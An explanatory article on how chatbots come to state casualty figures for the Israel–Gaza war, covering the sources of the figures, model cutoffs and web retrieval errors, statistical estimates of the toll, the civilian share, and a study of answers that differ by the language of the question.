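# Chatbot answers on disputed casualty figures and facts of the Israel–Gaza war

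## The war's figures and how a chatbot comes to state them

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots, consumer products that run on language models. A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People ask chatbots how many people have died in Gaza, how many of the dead were fighters, or who was behind a particular strike. Israel and Hamas disagree on much of this, and the figures change every week, so a chatbot's answer depends heavily on whose account it draws on and how old that account is.

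The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, led an attack into Israel. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to the Associated Press report *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000 as Israel launches strikes* (Shurafa and Magdy, 2026). Israel's military campaign in response displaced most of Gaza's population of over two million and left large parts of the territory in rubble. A US-brokered ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025 and ended full-scale fighting. All the remaining hostages were back in Israel by June 2026.

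The rest of the agreement stalled. Hamas has not disarmed, Israeli troops have advanced instead of withdrawing, and Israeli strikes continue. On 18 November 2026 Israel began its first publicly announced ground offensive since the truce, according to The National's *Israel and Hamas failing to meet Gaza ceasefire commitments* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026) reports that the Board of Peace, which US President Donald Trump set up to oversee the plan, had just warned the UN Security Council that the ceasefire could collapse. Whether the war is over is also open to dispute. The US envoy Jared Kushner wrote on 1 December that it "was brought to an end", in a post reproduced in JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026), but Gaza's health authorities had reported 51 deaths in the last week of November. By then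 they had counted 74,795 deaths since October 2023, according to TRT Haber's *İsrail'in ateşkese rağmen Gazze'ye düzenlediği saldırılarda son 24 saatte 4 Filistinli*, 1,727 of them after the ceasefire began.

### Who issues the figures

The Gaza Health Ministry, which is part of the Hamas-led government and staffed by medical professionals, counts the dead. Shurafa and Magdy report that UN agencies and independent experts view its detailed records as generally reliable. El Balad's *ارتقاء 3 شهداء في غارة إسرائيلية بتل الهوى* (2026) carries a ministry statement from 21 November 2026, which said that hospitals had received nine dead in the previous 48 hours. The ministry also added 12 people whose files a committee had approved in the week since the last such addition. The running total therefore includes both new deaths and older ones that were registered late.

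The Government Media Office, a press office under Hamas, issues its claims separately from the ministry. Safa's *6,600 خرق لاتفاق وقف إطلاق النار بغزة واستشهاد 1,746 مواطنًا* (2026) reported the office's announcement on 6 December of 6,600 Israeli violations of the ceasefire and 1,746 dead. The number of dead is close to the one the ministry gave a week earlier. The number of violations can't come from hospital registers, and it depends on who decides what breaches the agreement.

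Israel's government and military publish their own losses and make claims about whom they have killed. Diario de Pernambuco's *Ataque aéreo israelense contra Gaza mata oito palestinos* (2026) reported a joint statement of 26 November in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Israel Katz said that about 80 Hamas "terrorists" had been killed in the previous month. They were making a claim about the status of the dead, which the Gaza health ministry's count does not specify.

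Two UN offices also appear often in answers about Gaza, and users easily confuse them. OCHA, the humanitarian coordination office, republishes figures from other sources. Its one-page *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 29 July 2026* (2026) takes Palestinian deaths from the Gaza Health Ministry, Israeli deaths on 7 October from Israeli media citing officials, and Israeli soldiers' deaths from the military's website. According to its disclaimer, OCHA attributes any figure the UN has yet to verify to its source. A chatbot that writes "according to the UN, 73,335 people have died" drops the attribution to the ministry. If it also cites the ministry, it presents a single source as two.

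OHCHR, the UN human rights office, verifies individual deaths against its own standard of proof. ReliefWeb's *Public Health Situation Analysis (PHSA) on Hostilities in the occupied Palestinian territory* (2026) reports OHCHR's count of killings between the start of the ceasefire and 27 February 2026. OHCHR recorded at least 224 near or east of the "Yellow Line", and 347 in attacks far from it. The line is the edge of Israeli-held territory inside Gaza, which lies to its east. OHCHR also sorts deaths by circumstance. Its *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2026) has separate entries for attacks on tents and for people killed near food distribution sites or along convoy routes. Because verification takes time and evidence, an OHCHR number can be much lower than the ministry's without contradicting it.

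### Four questions that users run together

Questions about the dead in Gaza can concern how many there were, who they were, who caused a given event, or what the conduct amounts to in law. Each needs different evidence. AP's *More than 1,000 people have been killed in Gaza during ceasefire* (2026) describes a strike near Khan Younis on 17 June 2026. Health officials at Nasser Hospital counted two dead and six wounded, and the Israeli military acknowledged the strike. The military called the target a "terrorist" without elaborating, while families at the hospital described a group of people near the beach in a tent camp. After one day there were answers on how many had died and who carried out the strike, but not on who the dead were. A legal judgment would need further evidence, such as what the attackers knew and what military gain they expected.

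Counts of the dead by age and sex are also easily confused with counts of civilians and fighters. Age and sex come from identity records, and OCHA's snapshot divides the identified dead into children, women, elderly people and men. Those records don't show whether someone was a civilian or a fighter, and the ministry does not distinguish between them. The number of men killed therefore can't be used as a count of fighters, or the number of women and children as a count of all civilians. Some people would be hard to classify even with full information. Diario de Pernambuco reported on 26 November that strikes had killed Jaled Husein Hashem Abu Nada, an undersecretary at the education ministry, and his wife. The Israeli military identified him as an official in Hamas's economy and education departments. There is little dispute about his job title, but there is about whether it makes him a fighter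 or a civilian.

News pages often address several of these questions in one sentence. A sentence in Yeni Şafak's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump on Gaza plan, White House says* gives a toll of more than 74,800, describes the dead and injured as mostly women and children, and calls this a genocide. The toll is close to the ministry's, but the description of the victims goes further than the ministry does. Shurafa and Magdy report that the ministry counts women and children as around half of the dead. Genocide is a legal conclusion that no death count can settle. Only the first three questions are at issue here.

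### How many people ask chatbots for news

About 10 per cent of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the institute's annual Digital News Report (2026), which supplied the data. Only 1 per cent named AI as their main source of news. Use is higher among the youngest respondents (17 per cent) than the oldest (5 per cent), and higher among people at either political extreme, who also tend to follow the news more closely.

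The most common way people use chatbots for news is to ask a follow-up question, which 42 per cent of users reported. A third ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust the news they get this way, against 17 per cent of non-users. Across 27 markets, 4 per cent of all respondents click through to the original source always or often. Since 9 per cent of people in those markets use chatbots for news, these habitual clickers make up somewhat under half of users. The rest mostly see whatever attribution the chatbot displays. These figures are self-reported and cover news in general; the Reuters Institute gives no figure for questions about Gaza.

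### Answers from memory

A chatbot can produce an answer in two ways. The first is to recall what its underlying model learned in training, which only includes data up to a date called the training cutoff. Developers seldom retrain the model, partly because adding new data can damage what it learned before, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains. The model therefore stays in use for months or years while its training data becomes outdated.

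*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a fact as a pair φ = (e, r) of an entity and a relation, such as Pennsylvania and its governor. The right answer holds for a period and then changes, but a model with cutoff τ encodes the answer as it stood at τ. Such a model may name Wolf when asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, although the governor was Shapiro. The paper distinguishes two sources of wrong answers about facts that have changed: stale recall, in which the model retrieves a name that was correct during training, and confabulation, in which it names someone who never held the office.

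Its example is an office that changes hands every few years, but the reported Gaza toll changes every few days, so any total a model gives from memory is out of date before the model reaches the public. In early August 2025 the reported toll was over 60,200, according to Combs's article *Incorrect Grok answers amid Gaza devastation show risks of blindly trusting AI*. A model that gave that number as current at the end of November 2026 would be about a fifth too low. The toll also kept rising after the ceasefire. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 26 November 2025* (2025) gives 69,785, which is 5,010 below the total a year later. New deaths since the ceasefire and bodies recovered from the rubble can account for at most about 2,600 of that rise. The committee that approves older cases presumably added most of the rest.

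Anyone who grades answers can use the dated tolls that OCHA publishes to distinguish stale numbers from invented ones. A wrong total is stale if it matches the toll from some past week, and if it matches none, the model probably made it up or mixed two figures.

The cutoff dates that developers state are only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) finds that the real cutoff may fall up to a few months after the stated one, and that some developers state none. A company can also add later facts through hidden instructions to its chatbot. The paper cites a reported instruction to Claude that included the winner of the US presidency, though the model's stated cutoff fell in the month of the election. A chatbot may thus have information about one recent event and nothing else from the same months. In a test of fact-checking,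 *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models performed much worse on material from after their cutoffs. A drop is what one would expect, but some of it could reflect harder claims, because the test compared different sets of claims from different years.

### Answers from the web

The second route is retrieval. The product sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the resulting pages, and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write the answer. This can correct an outdated total, and *RealFactBench* describes one case in which web search let a model refute a claim it had otherwise got wrong. However, *LLMLagBench* notes that models with search may not recognise that a question is time-sensitive. "How many people have died in Gaza?" contains no date, and a chatbot that treats the answer as fixed may not search.

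When a chatbot does run a search, its accuracy depends more on which page it finds than on how well it reads the page. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC news in February 2026. The questions covered general news rather than Gaza in particular. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8 per cent came from failing to find relevant material and 32.7 per cent from using a page on the same theme with different facts. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. In one of the errors, the BBC's Hindi service had given India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12 per cent and answered 10.

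A chatbot looking up the death toll in Gaza may find a page from August 2025 and another from last week, both naming the ministry. If it picks the older one, it will give an outdated total with a citation, which looks better founded than a guess. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines a worse case, in which an outdated page overrides an answer that the model would have got right on its own. A recent page can also be wrong. The Yeni Şafak sentence would give a chatbot a nearly current total along with an overstatement about who the dead were.

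The closest direct evidence on how chatbots report death tolls comes from a question about an earthquake. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists graded 2,709 answers that four assistants gave in May and June 2025. When the assistants were asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47 per cent of their answers had significant problems other than sourcing, one of the worst results in the set. Search Engine Journal reported that several assistants also named Francis as the current pope in late May, a month after his death. The products have since changed, and accuracy was much higher in the Stanford test, which used multiple-choice questions eight months later, so the 47 per cent is not a current error rate. In the EBU study, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

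### Why the same question gets different answers

Two people who type the same words into the same chatbot on the same day can read different numbers, partly because chatbots choose their words with some randomness. A language model produces text in small pieces and gives every candidate for the next piece a score z. The program then draws one candidate at random, with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. When T is close to zero, the program nearly always picks the candidate with the highest score, and at higher values it picks the others more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "more than" a model gives 69,000 a probability of 0.6 and 60,000 a probability of 0.3. Of ten people who ask, about six will read the first figure and three the second.

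Retrieval also makes answers vary. Search results shift from hour to hour, a small change in the query brings up different pages, and the product may search for one user and answer another from its training data. The differences between products are larger. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts automated access and some companies comply. Sometimes the answer changes because the ministry has published a new total.

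A screenshot of a single reply shows that a chatbot can give that answer. To learn how often it does, someone has to ask it the same question many times and record the date of each reply.

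## The casualty record against which answers are judged

A chatbot's answer about the number of dead in Gaza can be checked against a recorded count or a statistical estimate. A recorded count tallies deaths entered one by one in a register, and it misses deaths that nobody reports. A statistical estimate covers all deaths, recorded or not. Researchers infer it from a sample or from overlapping lists and give it with a margin of error.

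The Gaza Health Ministry's recorded death count had reached 74,812 by 5 December 2026, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), a report from WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The ministry had also counted 176,370 injured by the end of November, according to *Death toll from Israeli war of genocide in Gaza rises to 74,795* (Alsaidi, 2026). "Casualties" often includes both the dead and the injured. *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) reports 236,505 casualties by October 2025, of whom 169,430 were injured, so a chatbot that mistook the total for a death toll would give more than three times the number of deaths.

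### How the ministry records a death

Most entries start in a hospital. When a body reaches the morgue or a patient dies of wounds, staff record the death with the person's name, identity number, age and sex, where available. The ministry combines these records into a central list. To include people buried by relatives without going through a hospital, the ministry also has an online form where families can report a death. A committee reviews cases with incomplete details, and the ministry adds approved cases to the total.

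The ministry's bulletins give separate numbers for several of these routes. One from the end of October 2026, carried in ABNA24's *Gaza reports six killed and 26 injured in 48 hours*, lists four new deaths, two deaths from earlier wounds, 845 bodies recovered since the ceasefire, and 18 cases that the committee had approved since 24 October. The committee's additions can be much larger. It approved 292 cases in the week to 26 December 2025, according to a bulletin carried in Felesteen's *الصحة بغزّة* (2025), which also reported four new deaths in two days.

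Because of these late entries, the difference between two published totals doesn't show how many people died between those dates. The total rose by about 7,500 from 3 October 2025, when it was 67,075 according to Crawford, to the end of October 2026, but the ministry attributed only 1,580 of those deaths to the period after the ceasefire.

The total leaves out people whose bodies are still under the rubble. Hamas puts their number at about 10,000, according to Fabian's *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas*. It also leaves out deaths from disease and the collapse of health care, as The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) notes. The ministry reports malnutrition deaths separately, with at least 440 by January 2026. Israel disputes this figure, saying it includes people with severe underlying illnesses.

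The ministry's totals held up well in earlier wars. Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, writes that Israeli security agencies found them reliable. Even Aizenberg (2026), a harsh critic, accepts in *Everything You Need to Know About Gaza’s Fatality Numbers* that the overall totals fell within a plausible range, but he disputes who the dead were. He writes that Hamas first said it had lost 48 fighters in the 2009 war and months later admitted to 600–700, which matched Israel's estimate. If so, that is a good reason to distrust Hamas's statements about its own losses, but it has little bearing on the ministry's count of bodies.

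### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

Capture–recapture is a method for estimating how many deaths are missing from every list. Suppose that hospitals list 600 dead and families report 300, and that 180 people are on both lists. Hospitals thus recorded 180 of the 300 people whom families reported, or 60 per cent. If the families' list is a fair sample of all the dead, hospitals recorded 60 per cent of all the dead too, and their 600 names imply 1,000 deaths. In general,

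N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (600 × 300) / 180 = 1,000,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The two lists together name 720 people, which leaves 280 deaths that neither contains.

The result depends heavily on m. If different spellings hide 30 of the matches, the overlap falls to 150 and the estimate rises to 1,200. The simple formula also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If families mainly report people who never reached a hospital, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate will be too low if the same well-connected families appear on both lists. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which applied the method to another conflict, names accurate matching and independent lists as its main requirements. With three lists, researchers can relax the independence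 requirement by modelling how the lists depend on each other.

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used three lists: the ministry's hospital records, its online survey and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models of how the lists might depend on each other and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877.

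The ministry produced two of the three lists, so they are not fully independent of it. The estimate also depends on the choice of model, and the intervals across the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the bottom of that range is well above the ministry's count. The estimate covers only deaths from injuries, and LSHTM, the London university where the research was done, says the full toll of the war is likely to be higher.

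The ministry's figure is 41 per cent lower than the estimate, which makes the estimate about 70 per cent higher than the ministry's figure. Many readers have seen this misstated. The journal's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, says that the estimate is 41 per cent higher, and The New Arab repeats the mistake a year later with "around 40 percent higher". A chatbot that retrieves either page will probably repeat it too.

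### A survey of 2,000 households

The Gaza Mortality Survey, reported in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), collected its data from household interviews and did not use the ministry's lists. Interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They asked one adult in each to name everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, and then what had happened to each person. Listing the names first makes it harder to add dead cousins or neighbours from other households afterwards. Only 58 of the 2,058 households approached refused.

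The 2,000 households had 9,729 members before the war, of whom 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population by age, sex, home region and household size, and estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, which is 34.7 per cent below the estimate.

Each violent death in the sample stands for about 190 in the estimate, so a few badly hit places can shift the result. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths in the sample. Without that team's data, the estimate falls to 64,100, with an interval of 54,100 to 74,100, which is still above the ministry's count. The unweighted data give an estimate of 85,200.

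Some of the survey's gaps would make the estimate too low. Interviewers could not visit families with no surviving members, and they could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, although they interviewed people displaced from there. If mortality was higher among those who had stayed, the estimate could rise by 7–27 per cent. The researchers also counted the missing, an estimated 12,200 people, as alive. Respondents may have over-reported deaths, which would make the estimate too high. Spagat and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the households in their sample were smaller than average, but they say that the net direction of bias is uncertain.

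The survey and the capture–recapture study found undercounts of a similar size by different methods, which makes it much harder to attribute either result to a flaw in its method. Neither gives a current total. The survey's figure of 75,200 runs only to January 2025, while the ministry's similar figure of 74,812 covers another 23 months.

It is also unsafe to add 53 per cent to the latest count, because the ministry has since registered many older deaths, some of which must be among those the survey picked up. The ministry had already begun adding older deaths when the survey appeared. The New Arab gives the official toll in early 2025 as about 45,600, while the paper uses 49,090 for the same period. Nobody has published a comparable survey for the months since, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

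### Projections in the hundreds of thousands

Much higher figures also circulate. In 2024 Khatib, McKee and Yusuf suggested in a letter to The Lancet that the war might eventually cause 186,000 deaths. For each direct death in the recorded count, they added four indirect deaths from causes such as disease and lack of medical care, a ratio borrowed from other wars. No one had observed these additional deaths, and some were projected to occur later. In September 2025 Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, said that some scholars put the toll as high as 680,000, according to The New Arab.

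Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths in the first 15 months of the war, compared with 7,716 expected without a war. The excess of 8,540 (4,540 to 12,500) makes r about 0.11. Their result is incompatible with a claim by physicians who had worked in Gaza that 62,413 people had died of starvation by late 2024.

The ratio has probably risen since then, as the researchers say, because a body of food security experts declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025. The ministry's data for 2025 don't show such a rise. According to posts reproduced in The Western Journal's *Gaza Health Ministry Makes Massive Blunder* (2026), the ministry registered 24,650 deaths that year, 18,870 of them violent. The other 5,780 deaths were slightly fewer than the 6,043 that the US Census Bureau had projected for a normal year. The Western Journal, a partisan American site, takes this as proof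 that nobody died of anything except the fighting and ordinary causes. But the ministry's register missed many violent deaths, so it may well have missed people who died of illness in tents too.

A death toll of 680,000 would be about 30 per cent of the pre-war population. Crawford gives an estimate that 2.1 million people were still in Gaza in 2025, down from 2.2 million, and that about 100,000 had left. That estimate may rely partly on the official toll, so it is not an independent check, but anyone who claims 680,000 deaths has to point to evidence for them.

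### Criticisms of the ministry's count

The most common criticism of the ministry's figures is that Hamas runs the ministry. Two weeks into the war, US President Joe Biden said he had "no confidence" in the figures, and in 2024 Congress barred the Pentagon from publicly citing them as authoritative, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Military Found Gaza Health Ministry Death Toll Was Accurate*. Hamas has an interest in the number, which is a reason to check it, and the checks so far point to an undercount. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reviews the dispute and reports that recent studies found no systematic over-reporting.

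Abraham Wyner of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the daily increases in reported deaths in late 2023 were too regular to be real. He graphed the running total, which tends to look smooth even when the daily numbers vary a good deal. Wyner has since told The Intercept that the totals "were never wildly wrong" and that his dispute was over the share of women and children.

Other critics examined the names. When the toll stood at just over 30,000, the ministry acknowledged that it had yet to identify about 11,000 of the dead, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, called this shoddy work. Most of that gap has since closed. The analyst who posts as GabrielEpsteinX (2026) counted 68,820 entries without duplicates in a list running to 10 November 2025. A later list, described in a post that The Western Journal reproduces, has 72,835 entries up to 7 May 2026.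 The toll passed 73,000 only in mid-June, according to PBS's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026), so almost every death in it now has an entry.

The ministry has also removed names from its lists. In 2025 critics found that thousands were gone, many of them reported by families through the online form. Officials said they had withdrawn the names for review. Some of those people may have died of natural causes or not died at all, so the critics had found a real weakness in the family reports. But an organisation trying to inflate the toll would be unlikely to delete thousands of names.

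Critics also say that the ministry's list contains people who would have died anyway. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2025) checked the list for deaths among its own staff and their families, and found most of the violent deaths and none of the non-violent ones. The sample of about 2,500 people was not representative of Gaza, and a few natural deaths could still be on the list, but they can't explain the overall toll. If all 7,716 natural deaths expected by January 2025 had been included in the ministry's 49,090, the ministry would have recorded only about 41,400 violent deaths, even further below the survey's 75,200.

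Some of the dead were killed by Palestinian armed groups. The Jerusalem Post reports Israeli evidence that about 13 per cent of Hamas's rockets misfired up to early 2024, and also says that Hamas executed opponents. The ministry's total does not separate these deaths from the rest. The share of deaths caused by misfires cannot be inferred from the misfire rate, and Israel has published no estimate of how many people the misfires killed.

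### OCHA's change of May 2024

The criticism of the age and sex figures is better supported, and it peaked when the UN changed its tables. On 6 May 2024 OCHA, the UN humanitarian office, listed more than 14,500 children and 9,500 women among about 34,700 dead. Two days later it listed 7,797 children and 4,959 women, though the total had risen slightly, to about 34,800. News sites and commentators announced that the UN had halved the toll, or at least the toll of women and children.

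OCHA had changed its source. The earlier breakdown came from the Government Media Office, the Hamas-run press office, and covered all the reported dead. The new one came from the Gaza Health Ministry and covered only the 24,686 people it had fully identified. This smaller base accounted for about 60 per cent of the drop. At the old proportions, 24,686 people would have included some 17,000 women and children. The other 40 per cent arose because women and children made up about 69 per cent of the dead in the press office's breakdown but 52 per cent in the ministry's.

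*Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* shows the same discrepancy in the number of men killed. At the end of April 2024, the Government Media Office's figures implied 9,780 men among the dead, while the ministry's implied an estimated 14,675. OCHA's revision discredited the Media Office's claim that about 70 per cent of the dead were women and children, which the ministry's records had never supported. The Intercept recounts that Elliott Abrams of the Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless cited the revision as evidence that the ministry's data were "not credible".

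The household survey has since confirmed the ministry's proportions. Spagat and colleagues found that women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 per cent of violent deaths (50.4 to 61.9), against 54.0 per cent in the ministry's data. OCHA still breaks down deaths only for identified people. The July 2026 breakdown in its *Reported impact snapshot* (2026) covers people identified by the end of 2025, so the categories add up to less than the total next to them.

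### What the Israeli military accepted in January 2026

On 29 January 2026 several Israeli outlets, citing a briefing by a senior officer speaking anonymously, reported that the military now accepted the ministry's total. Fabian reports that the officer put the toll at around 70,000, while JTA (2026) gives approximately 71,000. The ministry's count at the time was 71,667. The public broadcaster Kan attributed the information to COGAT, the defence ministry body that deals with civilian affairs in Gaza, according to a CNN report carried by ABC57 (*Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*).

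The military did not confirm any of this on the record. A day later its spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote that the details "do not reflect official" data and that any publication would come through official channels, but he did not offer another number. A spokesperson didn't answer when CNN asked whether the military held data on Palestinian deaths. Israel has therefore not officially accepted the toll, but citing Shoshani's statement as a rebuttal of the ministry's figures is misleading.

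There were signs before the briefing that Israeli commanders used numbers like the ministry's. ABC57 quotes Herzi Halevi, a former chief of staff, as saying in September 2025 that more than 200,000 people in Gaza had been killed or injured, close to the ministry's combined figure. In October 2026, The Times of Israel's *Hamas-run Health Ministry* (2026) still reported that the military believed the toll to be largely accurate. Israeli acceptance of these figures is stronger evidence than a neutral party's would be, because Israel had every reason to announce a lower number if it had one.

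The military was still working out how many of the dead were fighters and how many people had died directly from the fighting, and it rejected the figures for starvation. JTA points out that Israel had long contested the tolls of single incidents more than the overall total. An accurate total after two years doesn't show that the first number announced after a given strike was right.

### How many of the dead were civilians

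Since the ministry doesn't record who was a fighter, every estimate of the civilian share borrows the number of fighters from somewhere else:

civilian share = 1 − (fighters killed ÷ total killed).

The fighter count and the total death toll must cover the same period and place. Combining an early count of fighters with a recent total makes the civilian share too high. The 1,600 attackers whom Israel says it killed on its own territory on 7 October should be left out because they are not in Gaza's toll. Ynet's *Over half of Hamas' military operatives still alive, IDF report estimates* gives the military's mid-2024 figure of 14,000 fighters "eliminated or arrested", which can't be used as a count of deaths because many of those people were alive in prison.

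The lowest count of fighters killed comes from an Israeli military intelligence database that journalists revealed in August 2025. Irish Examiner's *Revealed* (2025) reports that as of May 2025, when the overall death toll was 53,000, the database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. The highest figure comes from the Israeli research centre ICGS, which assumes about 30,000. The Israeli military's public claims lie between the two.

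| Date | Source of the fighter count | Fighters killed | Total killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Intelligence database | 8,900 | 53,000 | 83% |
| October 2025 | Military's claim before the ceasefire | 22,000 | 67,075 | 67% |
| January 2026 | Military's claim in The Jerusalem Post | 25,000 | 71,667 | 65% |
| 2026 | ICGS | 30,000 | 72,037 | 58% |
| October 2026 | Military's claim in The Times of Israel | 24,000 | 74,377 | 68% |

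Counting only the fighters' deaths that the database marks as certain raises the first result to 86 per cent, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. Published estimates of the civilian share therefore run from 58 to 86 per cent. Including the 10,000 people thought to be under the rubble would raise the last row from 68 to 72 per cent, so most of the spread comes from differences in the number of fighters counted as dead.

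The passage of time can't explain the gap between the database and the military's claim. The fighter count would have had to grow by 13,100 between May and October 2025, while the total grew by about 14,100, so more than nine in ten of the added deaths would have been fighters. The two figures must be based on different ways of counting. The database contains named individuals, and intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the true number was probably higher because the database leaves out some operatives. The public claim is larger, but the military has not published names or evidence that would let outsiders check it.

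The share of men among the dead allows a rough test of these claims. If 46 per cent of the dead are men aged 18 to 64, as in the ministry's data to January 2025, and nearly all fighters belong to that group, then the database implies that about 37 per cent of the men killed were fighters. The military's figure of 22,000 implies 71 per cent, and ICGS's figure of 30,000 implies about 90 per cent. The ICGS figure would mean that only about one in ten of these men was a civilian, in a war where bombs often hit homes and shelters. The test can't show which of the lower figures is right.

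ICGS argues that not all of its remaining 42,000 or so dead were civilians killed by Israel, because some died of natural causes or by Palestinian fire. But fighters would be a majority of those killed by Israel only if more than 12,000 of the 42,000 died in those ways, and no one has shown numbers that high. The Times of Israel reports that Israeli officers estimate two to three civilians killed for every fighter, which means civilians make up 67–75 per cent of those killed.

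The proportion may have changed since the ceasefire. Men made up 65 per cent (1,031) of the 1,583 people killed up to the end of October 2026, according to Felesteen's *143 شهيداً.. الصحة تعلن حصيلة شهداء أكتوبر بغزة* (2026). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* (2026) reported that about 420 fighters had been killed since the ceasefire and that at least half of the dead were likely combatants. The ministry had counted more than 1,000 dead by then, so 420 would be at most 42 per cent of the total.

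### Where the main claims stand in December 2026

There is strong evidence that at least about 75,000 people have died from the violence, that the Gaza health ministry's count was well below the real number in early 2025, and that women, children and older people make up somewhat over half of the dead. The claim that most of the dead were civilians is also well supported, because even Israel's own public claims imply it, although no one has classified the dead one by one.

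The number of violent deaths to date is uncertain because no survey has covered the period since January 2025 and the ministry has been filling in older cases. The number of people who have died of hunger and disease since January 2025 is also uncertain. The civilian share could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to over four-fifths, and the number killed by misfired rockets or by Hamas is unknown. The evidence does not support a chatbot answer that gives an exact figure for any of these.

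Several popular claims are wrong. The ministry did not invent or grossly inflate its total, and the UN did not halve the death toll in May 2024. The claim that 70 per cent of the recorded dead were women and children does not match the ministry's records. Israel has not officially endorsed the ministry's total. The figures in the hundreds of thousands that circulate as death tolls are projections, and indirect deaths had not reached four times violent deaths by January 2025.

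## Experiments that change only the user's language or location

Chatbots may give people on opposite sides of the war different tolls for the same event because they ask in different languages or from different countries. Researchers can test this by asking the same question in two languages, or from two places, and changing nothing else. Only one published experiment appears to have done this with casualty numbers, and the Israeli airstrikes it covered all happened before the present war. Two other comparisons cover the present war but report no casualty figures.

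### Fifty airstrikes, asked about in Hebrew and Arabic

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when they began the study. They drew 50 Israeli airstrikes at random from the UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset, a register of violent events based on international news reports. Each question named the attacker, date and place. One asked how many people died in the Israeli airstrike of 21 August 2014 in the Nuseirat refugee camp. For comparison, they also drew 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets and asked about them in Turkish and in Kurmanji, a widely spoken form of Kurdish.

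A script used GPT-3.5 to translate each question into Hebrew or Arabic, put it to a fresh session in that language, and used GPT-3.5 to translate the answer back into English for the researchers to code by hand. It asked each question 50 times per language, at a temperature of 0.6 so that the answers varied. Every session opened with an instruction that the model was an expert in quantitative military history, because ordinary instructions produced too many answers without an exact number. Native speakers checked a random sample of the translations.

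For each strike, the researchers averaged the Arabic numbers (A) and the Hebrew numbers (H) and calculated

gap = (A − H) / ½(A + H).

They then averaged the gaps over all strikes for which both languages had produced a number. The average gap between Hebrew and Arabic was 34 per cent, with a standard error of 11 points and the higher numbers in Arabic. For the Turkish strikes it was 33 per cent, with a standard error of 12 points and the higher numbers in Kurdish. A 95 per cent interval for the Hebrew–Arabic gap would run from roughly 12 to 56 per cent, so the experiment gives good evidence that there was a gap but only a rough idea of its size.

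In both conflicts, the numbers were lower in the attacker's language. Models generally perform worse in languages with less training text, which might explain the lower numbers in Hebrew, since it has far fewer speakers than Arabic. The Turkish strikes help to rule out that explanation, because the numbers were lower in Turkish even though it has far more speakers than Kurmanji.

### Three different readings of 34 per cent

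Two versions of the study are in circulation, with different results. In the earlier one, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), estimates were 27 per cent (plus or minus 11) lower in the attacker's language. It covered only ten strikes per conflict and asked each question ten times. The 27 per cent combines both conflicts, and the figure for Hebrew and Arabic alone was 26. The later figure of 34 per cent is the better estimate because it comes from five times as many strikes, but the eight-point difference from 26 is well within the margin of error.

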